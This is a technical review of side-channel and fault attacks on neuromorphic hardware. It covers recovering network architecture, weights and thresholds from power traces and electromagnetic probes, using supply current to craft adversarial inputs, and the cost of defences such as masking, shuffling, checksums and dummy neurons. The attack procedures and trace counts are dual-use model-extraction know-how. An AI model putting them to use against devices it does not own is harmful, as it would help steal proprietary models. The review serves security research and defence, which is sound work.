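An attacker could probably train on one unit and attack another, because most of the information about the label comes from spike activity rather than quirks of the individual device. Spike activity accounted for about 0.68 bits, or 88 per cent of the total, and device quirks for about 0.09 bits. Recurrent circuits that change smoothly instead of spiking, built on the same kind of substrate, leaked less. On one data set their area under the curve was 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the spiking circuit, and the error in recovering their internal states was 0.26.

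*FlexSpy* describes simulating its supply-current traces in Cadence Virtuoso, a circuit-design program, and adding noise and small timing shifts, although one figure caption calls the current "measured". The researchers built *FlexSpy* to find leaks before fabrication, and they use it to test random spike timing and current balancing as defences.

The simulation may also overstate what an attacker could measure. It records the current at the output of the power network, which appears to be the side nearer the circuit. A measuring resistor in the external supply line would normally sit on the other side of the board's smoothing capacitor. With the paper's example values of 10 kilohms and 30 microfarads, that capacitor evens out the current over about 0.3 seconds, whereas the simulated windows last milliseconds. A resistor in the battery lead might therefore show little, though an attacker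 with physical access could remove the capacitor or measure on the circuit's side of it.

### Reading a network's architecture from memory arrays

Memristive grids leak information in a similar way. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) recovered the architecture of LeNet, a small conventional image classifier, from simulated power traces. The chip divides the network among tiles, each with a 128-by-128 grid of resistive memory and four converters that turn the column currents into numbers. The attacker knows the hardware but nothing about the network, and sends in one image at a time.

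LeNet occupied 23 tiles. Tiles that start together belong to the same layer, and the order in which they start gives the order of the layers. A convolutional layer repeats its calculation many times as it slides a small filter across the image, while a fully connected layer calculates only once. This difference in the traces revealed two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

An attacker can work out each layer's size from how long the converters run. In a full tile, each converter runs 16 times to read all 128 columns. In the first fully connected layer, the converters in some tiles stopped after 12 conversions, so those tiles used only 96 columns. Three full tiles and one partial tile side by side make 480 columns. The chip uses four columns for each output because it has to represent the weight's sign and because one memory cell can't hold a full 8-bit weight. The layer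 therefore has 120 outputs.

Average power reveals filter size because using more rows draws more current. The second convolutional layer has six input channels, so a filter 5 pixels wide needs 6 × 25 = 150 rows, which fill one 128-row tile and 22 rows of the next. The second tile should therefore draw about 17 per cent as much power as the first. The measurement can be rough because the width must be a whole number, and any figure up to about 42 per cent still gives a width that rounds to 5.

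Noise mattered more for the running times. At 10 billion samples per second, the attack found the size of every layer with 2 milliwatts of noise but failed on fully connected layers with 3 milliwatts. At 200 million samples per second, it failed on those layers even without noise. Fully connected layers calculate only once per image, which gives the attacker fewer chances to see where the converters start and stop.

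The attacker in this study needs a separate power trace from each tile, which the shared supply line does not provide. Wang and colleagues suggest either etching the chip to reach each tile's own power wires or using a fine electromagnetic probe, since a comparable tile is half a millimetre across. In a trace from the shared supply line, the layers would still appear one after another, but the signals from tiles within a layer would overlap.

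The power figures for the components come from a 28-nanometre process, but the traces are simulated, and Sorrentino and colleagues note that no one has validated the attack on a fabricated chip. They describe one comparable attack on digital hardware, MERCURY, that used real measurements. It recovered the layout of conventional networks from voltage fluctuations in an NVIDIA accelerator design running on an FPGA, with an error rate below 1 per cent. This suggests that an attacker can recover a network's architecture from a power trace despite real noise, though an FPGA has none of the analog currents in a memristive grid.

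A spiking version of the memristive chip might leak less about its size. If every column feeds its own neuron, there is no shared converter whose running time reveals the number of columns. The power trace would still reveal the start times and the average current.

An attacker who knows the architecture still has to recover the weights. The thesis *Analog CiM Security Analysis* examines the converters of a resistive-memory accelerator whose weights take only three values. The converters contain a voltage-controlled oscillator, and the thesis identifies two leaks through which an attacker could reconstruct the weights. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports successful power attacks on an unprotected design that uses ordinary digital SRAM. Neither work uses a spiking network.

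### Using power to craft misleading inputs

An attacker may want to fool the network without copying it. Small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and the attacker has to know which pixels matter most. Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, showed in simulation that the total current of a memory grid helps to find them. That current is

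$$i_{total} = \sum_j v_j\, G_j$$

where $v_j$ is the voltage on input $j$ and $G_j$ is the total conductance of the devices connected to it. If the attacker applies a voltage to one input and grounds the rest, dividing the current by the voltage gives $G_j$. Merkel assumes that one of the two devices behind each signed weight always has a conductance close to zero, which saves power, so $G_j$ is proportional to the sum of the weights' sizes without their signs. An input with weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 gives the same reading as one with weights of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

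This sum is a good guide to which pixels matter on average. Its correlation with a pixel's average effect on the network's error over the test images was between 0.87 and 0.98 for two image sets and two types of output. For individual images, the average correlation was only 0.26 to 0.70. An attacker can therefore choose a pixel that is usually important, but it may not be the best one for a particular image.

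Merkel tested this by changing the single pixel with the largest sum. This change reduced accuracy more than changing a random pixel did, and brightening the pixel worked better than darkening it. Changing several pixels tended to work less well, because the current doesn't reveal whether to brighten or darken each one. For ten pixels, the chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a thousand.

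An attacker who also sees the network's outputs can train a copy to match both the outputs and the power consumption, then use the copy to design misleading images. In Merkel's simulations, this made attacks more efficient. The advantage exists only when the attacker can make few queries. With a linear output and no noise, the attacker could recover every weight from the outputs alone by making as many independent queries as the network has inputs.

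These experiments cover one-layer networks without spiking neurons. Sorrentino and colleagues report that *Power Analysis Attacks on NVM Crossbar-based Neuromorphic Systems* (Merkel and Su, 2025) extends the approach to networks with several layers, and that the attacker needs no knowledge of the training data. Measuring every pixel of an MNIST image takes 784 queries. Merkel and Su reduced this number with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier measurements to choose the next one. Such a search should work best when neighbouring pixels have similar sums. Merkel found that they do for handwritten digits, but that the sums change abruptly from pixel to pixel for colour photographs.

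The later study is also a simulation, and it still needs testing with the imperfections of real memory grids. For example, wire resistance makes a device's current depend on its position as well as its conductance, which would distort the sums. But spiking inputs might make the measurement easier. If spikes are sparse enough that only one input is active at a time, that input's sum appears in the trace during normal operation, and the attacker doesn't have to ground the others.

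## Recovering weights and thresholds from digital spiking networks

When a spike reaches a digital neuron, the chip adds the connection's weight to the membrane potential and stores the sum in a register. Each register bit that flips charges or discharges a small capacitance, so the chip draws more current at that clock tick when more bits flip. The number of flipped bits, called the Hamming distance, depends on the secret weight, so correlation power analysis (CPA) can infer the weight from the current.

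*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey of work on conventional networks, describes an FPGA attack that focuses on registers because they affect the chip's power consumption much more than the logic between them does.

### Guessing a weight from bit changes

Suppose a neuron's potential is 12, or 01100 in binary, and a spike arrives on a connection whose weight is 5. The new potential is 17, or 10001, and four bits change. If the weight were 4, the new potential would be 16, or 10000, and three bits would change. The attacker doesn't know how much current a single bit change draws, so one update isn't enough to tell the two weights apart, and the attacker compares the two guesses over several starting potentials.

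| Potential before the spike | Bits changed if the weight is 5 | Bits changed if the weight is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the true weight is 5 and the measurements have no noise, the current has a correlation of 1 with the middle column and only 0.56 with the last column. Separating the two guesses requires measurements at some odd potentials. When the potential is even, a weight of 5 always changes exactly one more bit than a weight of 4, and correlation ignores this constant difference.

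For a guess $d$ and an instant $c$ in the traces, the correlation is

$$\rho_{d,c} = \frac{\sum_m (h_{m,d} - \bar{h}_d)(t_{m,c} - \bar{t}_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (h_{m,d} - \bar{h}_d)^2 \, \sum_m (t_{m,c} - \bar{t}_c)^2}}$$

where $h_{m,d}$ is the number of bit changes that guess $d$ predicts for trace $m$, $t_{m,c}$ is the measured value of that trace at instant $c$, and the bars mark averages over all traces. The guess with the highest correlation is probably the right one.

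The neuron's potential is zero after a reset, and the attacker chooses which spikes the neuron receives, so the attacker can calculate the potential at every later step from a guess at the weights.

### An attack on 100 parallel neurons

Probst and colleagues first published their attack in 2023. Their target was an FPGA running one layer of 100 non-leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with random 4-bit weights and 13-bit membrane registers. Each input spike travels over a shared bus as an address. All 100 neurons look up their own weight for that address and add it in the same clock cycle. The attacker controls the inputs and has opened the chip's package, but can't read the memory or watch the bus.

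The attack uses only two inputs at a time, so 4-bit weights give 256 possible combinations. Three inputs would give 4,096. The researchers predict the bit changes at the twentieth clock cycle after a reset. By then, the two inputs can have sent up to 19 spikes in total, which allows 210 combinations of spike counts. The next spike can come from either input, so there are 420 transitions to compare.

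A later cycle would offer more variety, but the neuron might already have fired and reset, and the attacker can't predict when that happens without knowing the threshold. The researchers avoided this problem by setting the threshold to 1,000, well above the 300 that twenty spikes of the largest weight, 15, would add up to. On a product with a low threshold, the attacker would have to use an earlier cycle and work with fewer transitions. The researchers report that the attack works with fewer than 20 cycles.

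Counting bit changes can't distinguish every pair of weights. If both weights are positive, doubling them shifts the bits of the potential one place to the left and leaves the number of changes the same. Weights of 2 and 3 therefore give the same count as weights of 4 and 6. The researchers nonetheless report an attack without errors, perhaps because the wires of an FPGA differ enough to make the shifted pattern distinguishable. The ambiguity would also matter little to the attacker if it affected the whole neuron, since doubling all of a neuron's weights and its threshold doesn't change when it fires.

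### Why whole-chip power failed

The researchers recorded the chip's total power and its local electromagnetic emissions during the same runs. About 2,000 traces of the electromagnetic signal measured close to one neuron were enough to recover the weights, while even 2 million traces of the total power were not.

Instrument noise can't be the main reason for the failure, because the attack also fails in a simulation without noise. Probst and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated attacks for each layer size, using the total number of bit changes in the layer as the simulated power consumption. With 100 neurons, the attack narrowed the 256 pairs to four or fewer in only about 4.4 per cent of runs. Picking four pairs at random would include the right one 1.6 per cent of the time.

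The other 99 neurons obscure the target neuron's signal because they respond to the same spikes at the same moment, each with its own weights. If the neurons' bit changes were unrelated, any one neuron's changes would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the total. With just 420 different transitions, the best of 255 wrong guesses can easily reach that by chance. Repeating the same transitions averages out the instrument noise but not the other neurons' activity, which is the same every time.

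If 100 neurons have random weights, about 83 of the 256 possible pairs are correct for at least one of them. Even a perfect analysis of the total might show the attacker which pairs occur somewhere in the layer, but it would not show which neuron has which pair. A more elaborate statistical method might therefore extract more than CPA did but still not produce a working copy of the network.

The difficulty depends on how many neurons respond to the same spike, which the size of the layer indicates only roughly. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image. With 3-by-3 filters, a spike from one pixel reaches at most nine neurons per filter, however large the layer is. Total power might therefore reveal more in a convolutional layer, although neurons at different positions share weights, which changes the calculation.

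Attacks on conventional hardware face the same obstacle, but Probst and colleagues point out that earlier work did not examine it in detail. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) has since examined it for conventional networks in which the neurons of a layer process the same input value simultaneously.

### What the local measurement adds

A changing current produces a magnetic field that weakens quickly with distance. A small coil just above the bare silicon therefore picks up mainly the circuits beneath it. In this experiment, the signal came mostly from one neuron, even though the other 99 were also running.

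The researchers ran the FPGA at only 1 megahertz because capacitance smooths the power signal at higher speeds. They say electromagnetic attacks, such as the one using the coil, also work at higher clock frequencies. A supply trace from a product running at full speed would probably be even less informative than the one that failed in this experiment.

The attacker has to find a separate position for each neuron, so the effort grows with the size of the network. The figure of 2,000 traces also comes from patterns on two inputs. A neuron that receives a 784-pixel image has 392 such pairs. At 2,000 traces per pair, the attacker would need 784,000 traces for the neuron and 78 million for a layer of 100. The chip would need only about 26 minutes to run them at 1 megahertz, so most of the time would go into recording the data and positioning the coil. The work would be tedious but feasible for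 someone who owns the device.

### Finding the threshold

Once the attacker knows a neuron's weights, the threshold is easier to find. The attacker sends enough spikes to make the neuron fire at least once and guesses the threshold instead of the weights. Different guesses imply different reset times, and therefore different potentials afterwards.

If a neuron receives only spikes of weight 5 and fires when its potential exceeds a threshold of 22, it fires on the fifth spike, and its potential after the seventh is 10. With a threshold of 27, it fires on the sixth spike, and its potential after the seventh is 5.

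About 200 local traces were enough to find the threshold, a tenth of the number needed for the weights. Probst and colleagues say this is because there are few distinguishable thresholds and because a small change in the threshold can greatly alter the membrane potential many cycles later.

The attacker can't always find the exact threshold. In the researchers' example, a neuron has weights of 20 and 30 and a threshold of 45. Its potential can reach 40 or 50 but nothing in between, so every threshold from 40 to 49 produces the same spikes. The researchers put the precision at the smallest difference between two of the neuron's weights, but it can be finer because it depends on the spacing of the totals the neuron can reach. For example, weights of 3 and 5 differ by 2 but can add up to every total from 8 upwards.

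This uncertainty does not affect the attacker if the network's weights are fixed, because the copied neuron fires whenever the original does. On a chip that keeps learning, the weights change, and a neuron's inputs can add up to totals that were not possible before. A copy with a threshold of 41 could then start to behave differently from an original with a threshold of 45.

### Working through the layers

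The attacker can use the same test to find the size of the first layer by counting the positions at which one pair of weights stands out. A pair stands out when the neuron at that position responds directly to the attacker's inputs. If the neuron belongs to a later layer, no pair stands out because the attacker's predictions are based on the wrong inputs.

Once the attacker has recovered the first layer's weights and thresholds, they can calculate when each of its neurons fires. Those spikes are the known inputs to the second layer, so the attacker can repeat the attack there and then on each later layer in turn.

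Deeper layers are probably harder to recover than this suggests. The attacker can no longer send spikes to two chosen inputs, and must instead find images or patterns that make two first-layer neurons fire in useful combinations. If a neuron rarely fires, the attacker has few chances to measure its outgoing connections. Any error in recovering an early layer also carries into the predictions for later ones. Probst and colleagues say that their results for later layers look no different from those for the first, but their plots show first-layer neurons, and the hardware they describe has a single layer with random weights. Recovering a complete trained network and comparing its accuracy with the original's would be a stronger test.

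The attack also makes the demanding assumption that the attacker controls the inputs. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can only watch the inputs has to wait for suitable patterns. A camera or microphone connected directly to the spiking chip rarely produces spikes on just two inputs, so the attacker might have to disconnect the sensor and send spikes in its place.

### The 2025 journal version

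The journal version of the attack uses what Probst and colleagues call horizontal correlation power analysis. An ordinary, or vertical, attack compares the same instant across many traces, as the 2023 version did with the twentieth cycle. A horizontal attack also combines many instants within a single trace. Spiking neurons suit this approach because they add the same weights repeatedly during one run, and each addition gives another chance to test a guess. The attack should therefore require fewer traces and depend less on choosing the right cycle.

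As before, the new version recovers weights and thresholds from a feed-forward network, and the researchers checked it with local electromagnetic measurements on an FPGA. They also tested masking and shuffling as defences and found that both help but have limits.

### Counting spikes in the supply current

Another team did obtain useful information from the power of a whole FPGA. Caetano Garaffa, Aljuffri and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing the Secrets of Spiking Neural Networks*, studied the Izhikevich neuron, which imitates biological neurons more closely than the integrate-and-fire type:

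$$C\frac{dv}{dt} = k(v - V_{rest})(v - V_{th}) - u + I$$

$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\,[\,b(v - V_{rest}) - u\,]$$

Here $v$ is the membrane potential, $I$ the input and $u$ a recovery variable that restrains the neuron after it fires. When $v$ reaches a peak value, the neuron spikes, $v$ returns to a fixed level $c$, and $u$ rises by $d$. The constants $C$, $k$, $a$ and $b$ shape the spike.

The team first tried to recover weights from timing. In simulation, they applied five steady input rates to one neuron at every possible weight in a 17-bit number format and recorded the output rates in a table. To attack a neuron, they looked up the weight that matched its input and output rates. They tested weights of 80, 300 and 512 with 500 random inputs each and identified all three correctly. The test was favourable because the neuron under attack was a simulated copy of the one used to build the table.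 Weights below 50 never made the neuron fire, even at the highest input rate, so this method alone can't tell them apart.

The timing attack needs each neuron's output spikes, which are normally not accessible on a finished device. The team therefore tried to detect spikes in the measured supply current of an FPGA, on the same model of board that Probst and colleagues later used. Each spike produced a visible positive and negative peak, and the peaks grew with the number of neurons firing together. The team then trained a conventional neural network to count simultaneous spikes, from zero to five, in short windows of the trace.

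With up to five neurons on the chip, the count was always correct. The team then added neurons with random weights as background noise, keeping the number of simultaneous spikes at five or fewer. Accuracy on new traces was 95 per cent with 15 neurons, 75 per cent with 30, 85 per cent with 45 and 80 per cent with 60. The dip at 30 suggests that accuracy depends on the details of each experiment as well as the number of neurons. At 80 per cent accuracy per window, the chance of counting ten windows in a row correctly is about one in ten.

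Caetano Garaffa and colleagues propose combining the two methods to recover the first layer. With a fixed input, every neuron should fire at a regular rate, so an attacker could split the combined spikes into separate rates and look up a weight for each. They did not carry out this attack, and they leave hidden layers to future work.

A list of recovered weights doesn't show which hidden neuron each weight belongs to. The attacker could number the hidden neurons in any order without changing the network, but would still need to know which weights from inputs A and B go to the same neuron. Driving both inputs together could help match them, provided the spike counts are accurate enough.

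The supply current might also reveal the sign of a weight, because hardware usually stores signed numbers in two's complement, where small negative numbers begin with a long row of ones. In a 13-bit register, adding 3 to a potential of 2 changes three bits, while subtracting 3 changes twelve. A register whose potential often crosses zero would therefore draw noticeably more current. Knowing the sign of a signed 4-bit weight still leaves eight possible values.

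### What one supply trace can reveal

The FPGA results seem to conflict, but the two teams were looking for different things in layers of different sizes. Both measured supply current on the same type of board. One team could detect spikes from it, while the other found nothing useful.

| Quantity sought | Signal | Neurons running | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of simultaneous spikes, up to 5 | Supply current | 5 | Correct in every test |
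| Number of simultaneous spikes, up to 5 | Supply current | 60 | Correct in about 80% of tests |
| Two weights of one neuron | Whole-chip power | 100 | Not found with 2 million traces |
| Two weights of one neuron | Local emissions | 100, one near the coil | Found with about 2,000 traces |
| Threshold of one neuron | Local emissions | 100, one near the coil | Found with about 200 traces |

A supply trace is a sum over the whole chip, so it grows with the total number of spikes. Every other neuron makes the target neuron's share of the signal smaller. The trace can therefore be good evidence of how active a network is but poor evidence of any single weight. The simulated analog attacks *SCANN* and *FlexSpy* fit this pattern, since they also recover totals or overall activity from the supply.

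Whole-chip power measurements can still reveal individual weights if few circuits run in parallel. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* reports a power attack that recovered nine integer weights from a small FPGA grid of multipliers with 100,000 traces. Only the grid was on the chip, and according to the survey, larger grids still need study. The attack also works in Probst and colleagues' simulations when only one or a few neurons run in parallel. An attacker could therefore recover weights from a very small spiking network, such as one that detects a single spoken word, without removing the chip's package.

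### Commercial chips

No one appears to have published a measured attack that recovers weights from Loihi, TrueNorth or a commercial neuromorphic chip such as Akida. Sorrentino and colleagues say only that power leakage may extend to Loihi and TrueNorth. Caetano Garaffa and colleagues expect their analysis to be repeatable on those two chips, whose neurons also update a stored state and fire when it passes a threshold. But leakage depends on the circuits as well as the neuron model, and these chips differ from the FPGA designs in ways that could help or hinder an attacker.

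In Probst and colleagues' design, each of the 100 neurons has its own register and adder. In the layout that Raptis and colleagues describe as common, one controller updates the neurons in turn. Leakage from neurons within such a core would not overlap in time, so an attacker might separate them by time instead of position. Other cores would still be running, however. If successive neurons pass through the same register, the attacker would also need a new prediction model, because the register's previous value would belong to a different neuron.

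Loihi and TrueNorth also use asynchronous circuits. CPA compares the same step across many traces, and without a common clock that step may occur at slightly different times. The attacker would have to align the traces first, and any alignment error would weaken the correlation. Dedicated chips also pack their circuits more densely than an FPGA, so a coil of the same size would pick up signals from more of them at once.

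Akida's small weights would make guessing easy, since a pair has at most 256 possible values, as in the FPGA experiment. Because the chip's dynamic power follows synaptic activity, its supply current would probably reveal roughly how active the network is. It is still unknown whether a coil could isolate the processing of a single neuron on such a chip.

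## Defences and their cost in power and area

A designer can defend against fault injection by making the circuit insensitive to the disturbance, detecting the disturbance, or correcting the errors it causes. Against side channels, the designer can weaken the leaked signal or remove its dependence on the secret. These defences usually need extra transistors, current or memory, which is a drawback on chips chosen for their low power.

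### Steadying the current and the threshold

In *Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures*, Nagarajan and colleagues redesign each circuit that a supply shift disturbs. In the new current driver, an amplifier holds the voltage across the current-setting resistor equal to a fixed reference, so the current is

$$I = \frac{V_{ref}}{R}$$

and no longer depends on the supply. The new driver uses 3 per cent more power than the old one. It adds almost no area to the design, because the neurons' capacitors take up most of the space.

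The voltage-amplifier neuron also needs a steady threshold. The researchers replace its resistor divider with a bandgap reference, a circuit whose output barely changes with supply voltage or temperature. They cite a design whose output varies by ±0.56 per cent at room temperature, and they conclude that the loss of accuracy would fall to about zero. However, its designers characterised it for supplies of 0.85 to 1 volt, while the simulated attacks run from 0.8 to 1.2 volts. The low end is more worrying because a reference circuit tends to fail when its transistors have too little voltage. A rating for steady voltages is also weak evidence of protection against a fast glitch, which may pass through before the reference can respond.

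The reference adds 65 per cent to the area of the 200-neuron test network. One reference can serve many neurons, so this percentage falls as the network grows. If the same circuit served 10,000 neurons, it would add about 1.3 per cent.

A proposed defence for the axon hillock neuron replaces the first inverter with a comparator that takes its threshold from a bandgap reference. This increases power consumption by 11 per cent. The added area is reported to be negligible, presumably without counting the bandgap reference. The comparator corrects the time to the first spike, but the gaps between later spikes still depend on the supply voltage.

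Another option keeps the inverter and makes its upper transistor 32 times as wide as it is long. At 0.8 volts, the threshold then falls by 5.23 per cent instead of about 18 per cent, and the network loses 3.49 per cent of its accuracy instead of 85.65 per cent. The article reports that at 1.2 volts the threshold change increases by 3.2 per cent and the accuracy loss by 1.4 per cent. With this change, the neuron uses 25 per cent more power.

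The textbook formula for an inverter's switching point predicts the opposite. A supply change of $\Delta V$ moves the switching point by $\Delta V/(1+r)$, and a stronger upper transistor makes $r$ smaller, so the threshold should become more sensitive to the supply. The researchers may have measured the shift from the original half-volt threshold. Widening the upper transistor raises the threshold, as the same group later found in *SCANN*, so a drop in supply would bring it back towards half a volt. In that case, the neuron's threshold would be furthest from its intended value when there was no attack.

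The improvement from 85.65 to 3.49 per cent is also doubtful because the larger figure probably comes from a mismatch of voltage scales in the network simulation. When the researchers scaled the neuron's actual voltage range instead, the loss was at most 2.7 per cent. Few designers would accept a 25 per cent increase in power to avoid a loss that small.

Retuning the learning rule needs no new circuits, but it helps only chips that learn. Halving the STDP learning rates raised average accuracy under shifted thresholds by 0.83 per cent, and shortening the rule's time constant from 20 to 5 milliseconds raised it by 0.81 per cent. Using 150 neurons per layer raised it by 0.94 per cent but required 50 per cent more neurons.

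The researchers say these changes recover 30 to 47 per cent of the accuracy lost in their two mildest attacks. They seem to have divided the average gain by the loss from each attack. For the learning rate, 0.83 divided by 1.9 and by 2.7 gives 44 and 31 per cent, close to the reported 43 and 31. A setting that suits the task better would produce the same gain without any attack, so this is weak evidence of a defence.

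### The dummy neuron

Detecting a supply change takes much less power and area than preventing its effects. One defence adds a dummy neuron to each layer, with a driver that sends it a 100-nanosecond pulse of 200 nanoamps every 200 nanoseconds, regardless of activity in the rest of the network. With this constant input, the dummy should produce the same number of spikes in every 100-millisecond sampling period, so a different count signals a change in its supply. One extra neuron per hundred adds about 1 per cent to power and area.

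In simulation, changing the supply voltage altered the count by at least 10 per cent for both types of neuron. The alarm threshold has to be below that figure but above the normal variation from temperature and ageing, so the usable margin is less than 10 per cent.

The long sampling period hides brief faults. The dummy's average input is 100 nanoamps, which by the ideal integrator's formula makes an axon hillock neuron fire about every 10 microseconds, or 10,000 times per period. If a fault changes the firing rate by a fraction $x$ for a time $t$, the count over a period $T$ changes by

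$$\frac{\Delta N}{N} = x\,\frac{t}{T}$$

The table gives the result for a fault that changes the firing rate by 20 per cent.

| Length of fault | Change in spikes | Change in count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 2,000 | 20% |
| 50 ms | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 ms | 200 | 2% |
| 1 ms | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1 µs | 0 or 1 | At most 0.01% |

An alarm set at 10 per cent would not detect this fault if it lasted less than 50 milliseconds. An attacker who knew when the periods began could almost double that time by splitting the fault evenly between two periods. A working neuron of the same kind can fire thousands of times in 50 milliseconds.

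A shorter period would catch shorter faults. With a period of 1 millisecond, the normal count is about 100, and a 1-millisecond fault changes it by 20. But a single spike is then 1 per cent of the count, and the circuit makes 100 times as many comparisons, each of which could raise a false alarm. A glitch of a few nanoseconds would still end before the dummy neuron fired once.

A local fault changes a dummy neuron's count only if it reaches that neuron. In a layer of thousands of neurons, a laser could disturb one group and miss the dummy. The designer could spread several dummies across the layer, but each would use as much power and area as a working neuron.

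The researchers say the method works only against local supply changes, probably because it compares the dummy neurons with one another. If one layer's supply changes, its dummy's count stands out, but if the whole chip's supply changes, all the counts change together, and the dummies would miss the attack that needs only the supply line. Comparing each count with a stored number would detect this attack, provided that the chip times the sampling period with a clock that the supply cannot disturb. The dummies would also have to keep the old, supply-sensitive circuits, because the improved driver and threshold would make their counts less sensitive to supply changes.

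### Codes and checksums for stored weights

An error-correcting code adds check bits to stored data so that each single-bit error produces its own pattern of failed checks. With $m$ data bits and $k$ check bits, the error could be in any of $m + k$ places, and one more pattern has to mean "no error". The code therefore needs

$$2^k \geq m + k + 1$$

A further check bit lets the circuit detect two errors in the same word, though it can't correct them.

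| Data protected together | Check bits | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-bit weight | 4 | 100% |
| One 8-bit weight | 5 | 62.5% |
| Sixteen 4-bit weights | 8 | 12.5% |

Storing 8 check bits with every 64 bits of weights would take another 5 kilobytes in a unit with 40 kilobytes of weights, as on Akida. But the chip would have to read all 72 bits to check one weight. If the chip learns, it would also have to recalculate the check bits each time a weight changed.

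A laser spot that covers several memory cells can flip more bits than the error-correcting code can correct. Designers reduce this risk by interleaving words, so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. An attacker with precise control could still flip three bits in one word, which can look like a single error and cause the circuit to flip a fourth bit that was correct. If a glitch corrupts a sum on its way to memory, the chip stores the wrong value with valid check bits, so the code can't detect the error.

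*ReSpawn* (2021) arranges a spiking network's weights in memory around known faults and can also train the network to tolerate them. This could work against a low supply voltage that makes the same weak cells fail each time, but it would not stop a laser attack on cells that normally work.

Checksums protect the calculation as well as the stored weights. Suppose input A has weights of 2 and 3 to two neurons, and input B has weights of 1 and 4. The designer adds a third column that holds the sum of each input's weights, which is 5 for both. When both inputs spike, the neurons receive 3 and 7, and the third column gives 10, which matches their total. If a fault changes the 4 to 0, the neurons receive 3 and 3, and their total of 6 no longer matches the 10 from the third column.

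A second checksum can locate the error by counting the second neuron's weights twice. It gives 17, while the faulty outputs give 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, a shortfall of 8. Dividing 8 by the first checksum's shortfall of 4 gives 2, which identifies the second neuron, and the circuit adds the missing 4 to that neuron's input. In an analog memory grid, noise causes small mismatches even without a fault, so the circuit has to ignore small mismatches and therefore misses small faults.

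Sorrentino and colleagues describe a design for ferroelectric and resistive memory grids that uses two checksum blocks. The design recovers more than 90 per cent of the network's accuracy and moderately increases delay.

### Dropout, detection and triplicated outputs

Faults in the neurons themselves need other defences. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, in *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*, combine three methods and aim to add little area and power. The first is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network does not rely heavily on any one of them. Dropout adds no hardware, and it should limit the harm if a hidden neuron later falls silent.

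Training protects less against a neuron that fires constantly, since the network has never trained with one. For the remaining faults in hidden layers, added circuits detect the fault, either during operation or in a separate test. Fault hopping then simplifies recovery, apparently by silencing the faulty neuron and so turning a harmful fault into one the network can tolerate.

Each neuron in the output layer stands for one answer, so silencing it would remove that answer. The team therefore builds three copies of each output neuron and takes a majority vote. According to Sorrentino and colleagues, output neurons make up only 0.57 per cent of the neurons in the N-MNIST network and 0.04 per cent in the gesture network. Adding two copies of each would increase the neuron count by about 1.1 and 0.08 per cent, plus the voting circuits, compared with 200 per cent for triplicating every neuron.

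The vote works only if at least two of the three copies are right. A shift in a shared supply voltage affects all three in the same way, and so does a wrong weight if the copies share it. A laser would have to disturb two copies to change the result, which is harder if they are far apart.

Spyrou and colleagues tested the method in network simulations, using neuron faults taken from transistor models. Sorrentino and colleagues note that the area, power and delay of a complete hardware version still need to be measured.

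### Masking and shuffling

Correlation power analysis depends on predicting how many bits change in a register. Masking makes that number unpredictable by adding a new random number, the mask, to the stored value in each run. In a 5-bit register, which wraps round at 32, a potential of 12 with a mask of 25 is stored as 5. If a spike then adds a weight of 5, the register holds 10. Subtracting the mask gives the correct new potential, 17. An attacker who guesses the weight correctly still can't predict the register's bits without knowing the mask.

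Addition works directly on masked values, but comparison with the threshold does not, because a masked potential of 10 could stand for any value. The chip needs extra circuitry to compare the two without exposing the real potential. A spiking neuron may make this comparison after every input spike, so the extra circuitry would run whenever the neuron is active.

The published overheads are for conventional neural networks. *MaskedNet* (2019) introduced masking for neural networks in hardware and protected part of a network with one-bit weights and outputs. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) reviews this and later designs. A fully masked version from the *MaskedNet* group added only 3.5 per cent to the delay but had a 5.9-fold area overhead. Another design used a threshold implementation, a form of masking unrelated to a neuron's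 threshold. It had a 64 per cent area overhead and a 5.5-fold energy overhead, and it needed a cipher to generate its random numbers.

Even a correct masking scheme can leak through the circuit that implements it. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output may briefly take a wrong value that depends on both the mask and the masked data. In *Glitch Propagation through Flip-Flops Endangers Masking Schemes*, Reefat, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues (2026) argue that designers have to separate some operations in time to prevent such leaks.

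Chips with many units working in parallel may not need masking against an attacker who measures only total power. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* reports that the attack reliably recovered weights when up to eight units processed the same input value, but concludes that, in theory, total power reveals no weights when many more units work in parallel. Masking would still be useful against attacks that use local electromagnetic measurements, which succeeded against the FPGA network of 100 parallel neurons.

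Shuffling randomises the order of operations. If the targeted operation can occur at any of $n$ moments, its correlation at one fixed moment falls by about a factor of $n$, and the attacker needs roughly $n^2$ times as many traces. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can sum the signal over all $n$ moments and needs only about $n$ times as many. Shuffling over ten moments would thus raise the requirement for the 2,000-trace attack on a neuron's weights to about 200,000 traces, or about 20,000 if the attacker sums the signal.

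The order of input spikes can also change whether a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires above 22, has a potential of 20 and receives spikes with weights of +5 and −3. If the +5 comes first, the potential reaches 25 and the neuron fires. If the −3 comes first, the potential falls to 17 and then rises only to 22, so the neuron does not fire. Shuffling input spikes is therefore safe only if the chip adds them all before it checks the threshold.

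### Jitter, balancing and decoys

Sapui and colleagues propose two lower-overhead defences for flexible spiking circuits. The first, spike-time jitter, uses a small random current to shift the neuron's effective threshold, which varies the spike times by up to 5 per cent. The same spike then appears at different points in different traces.

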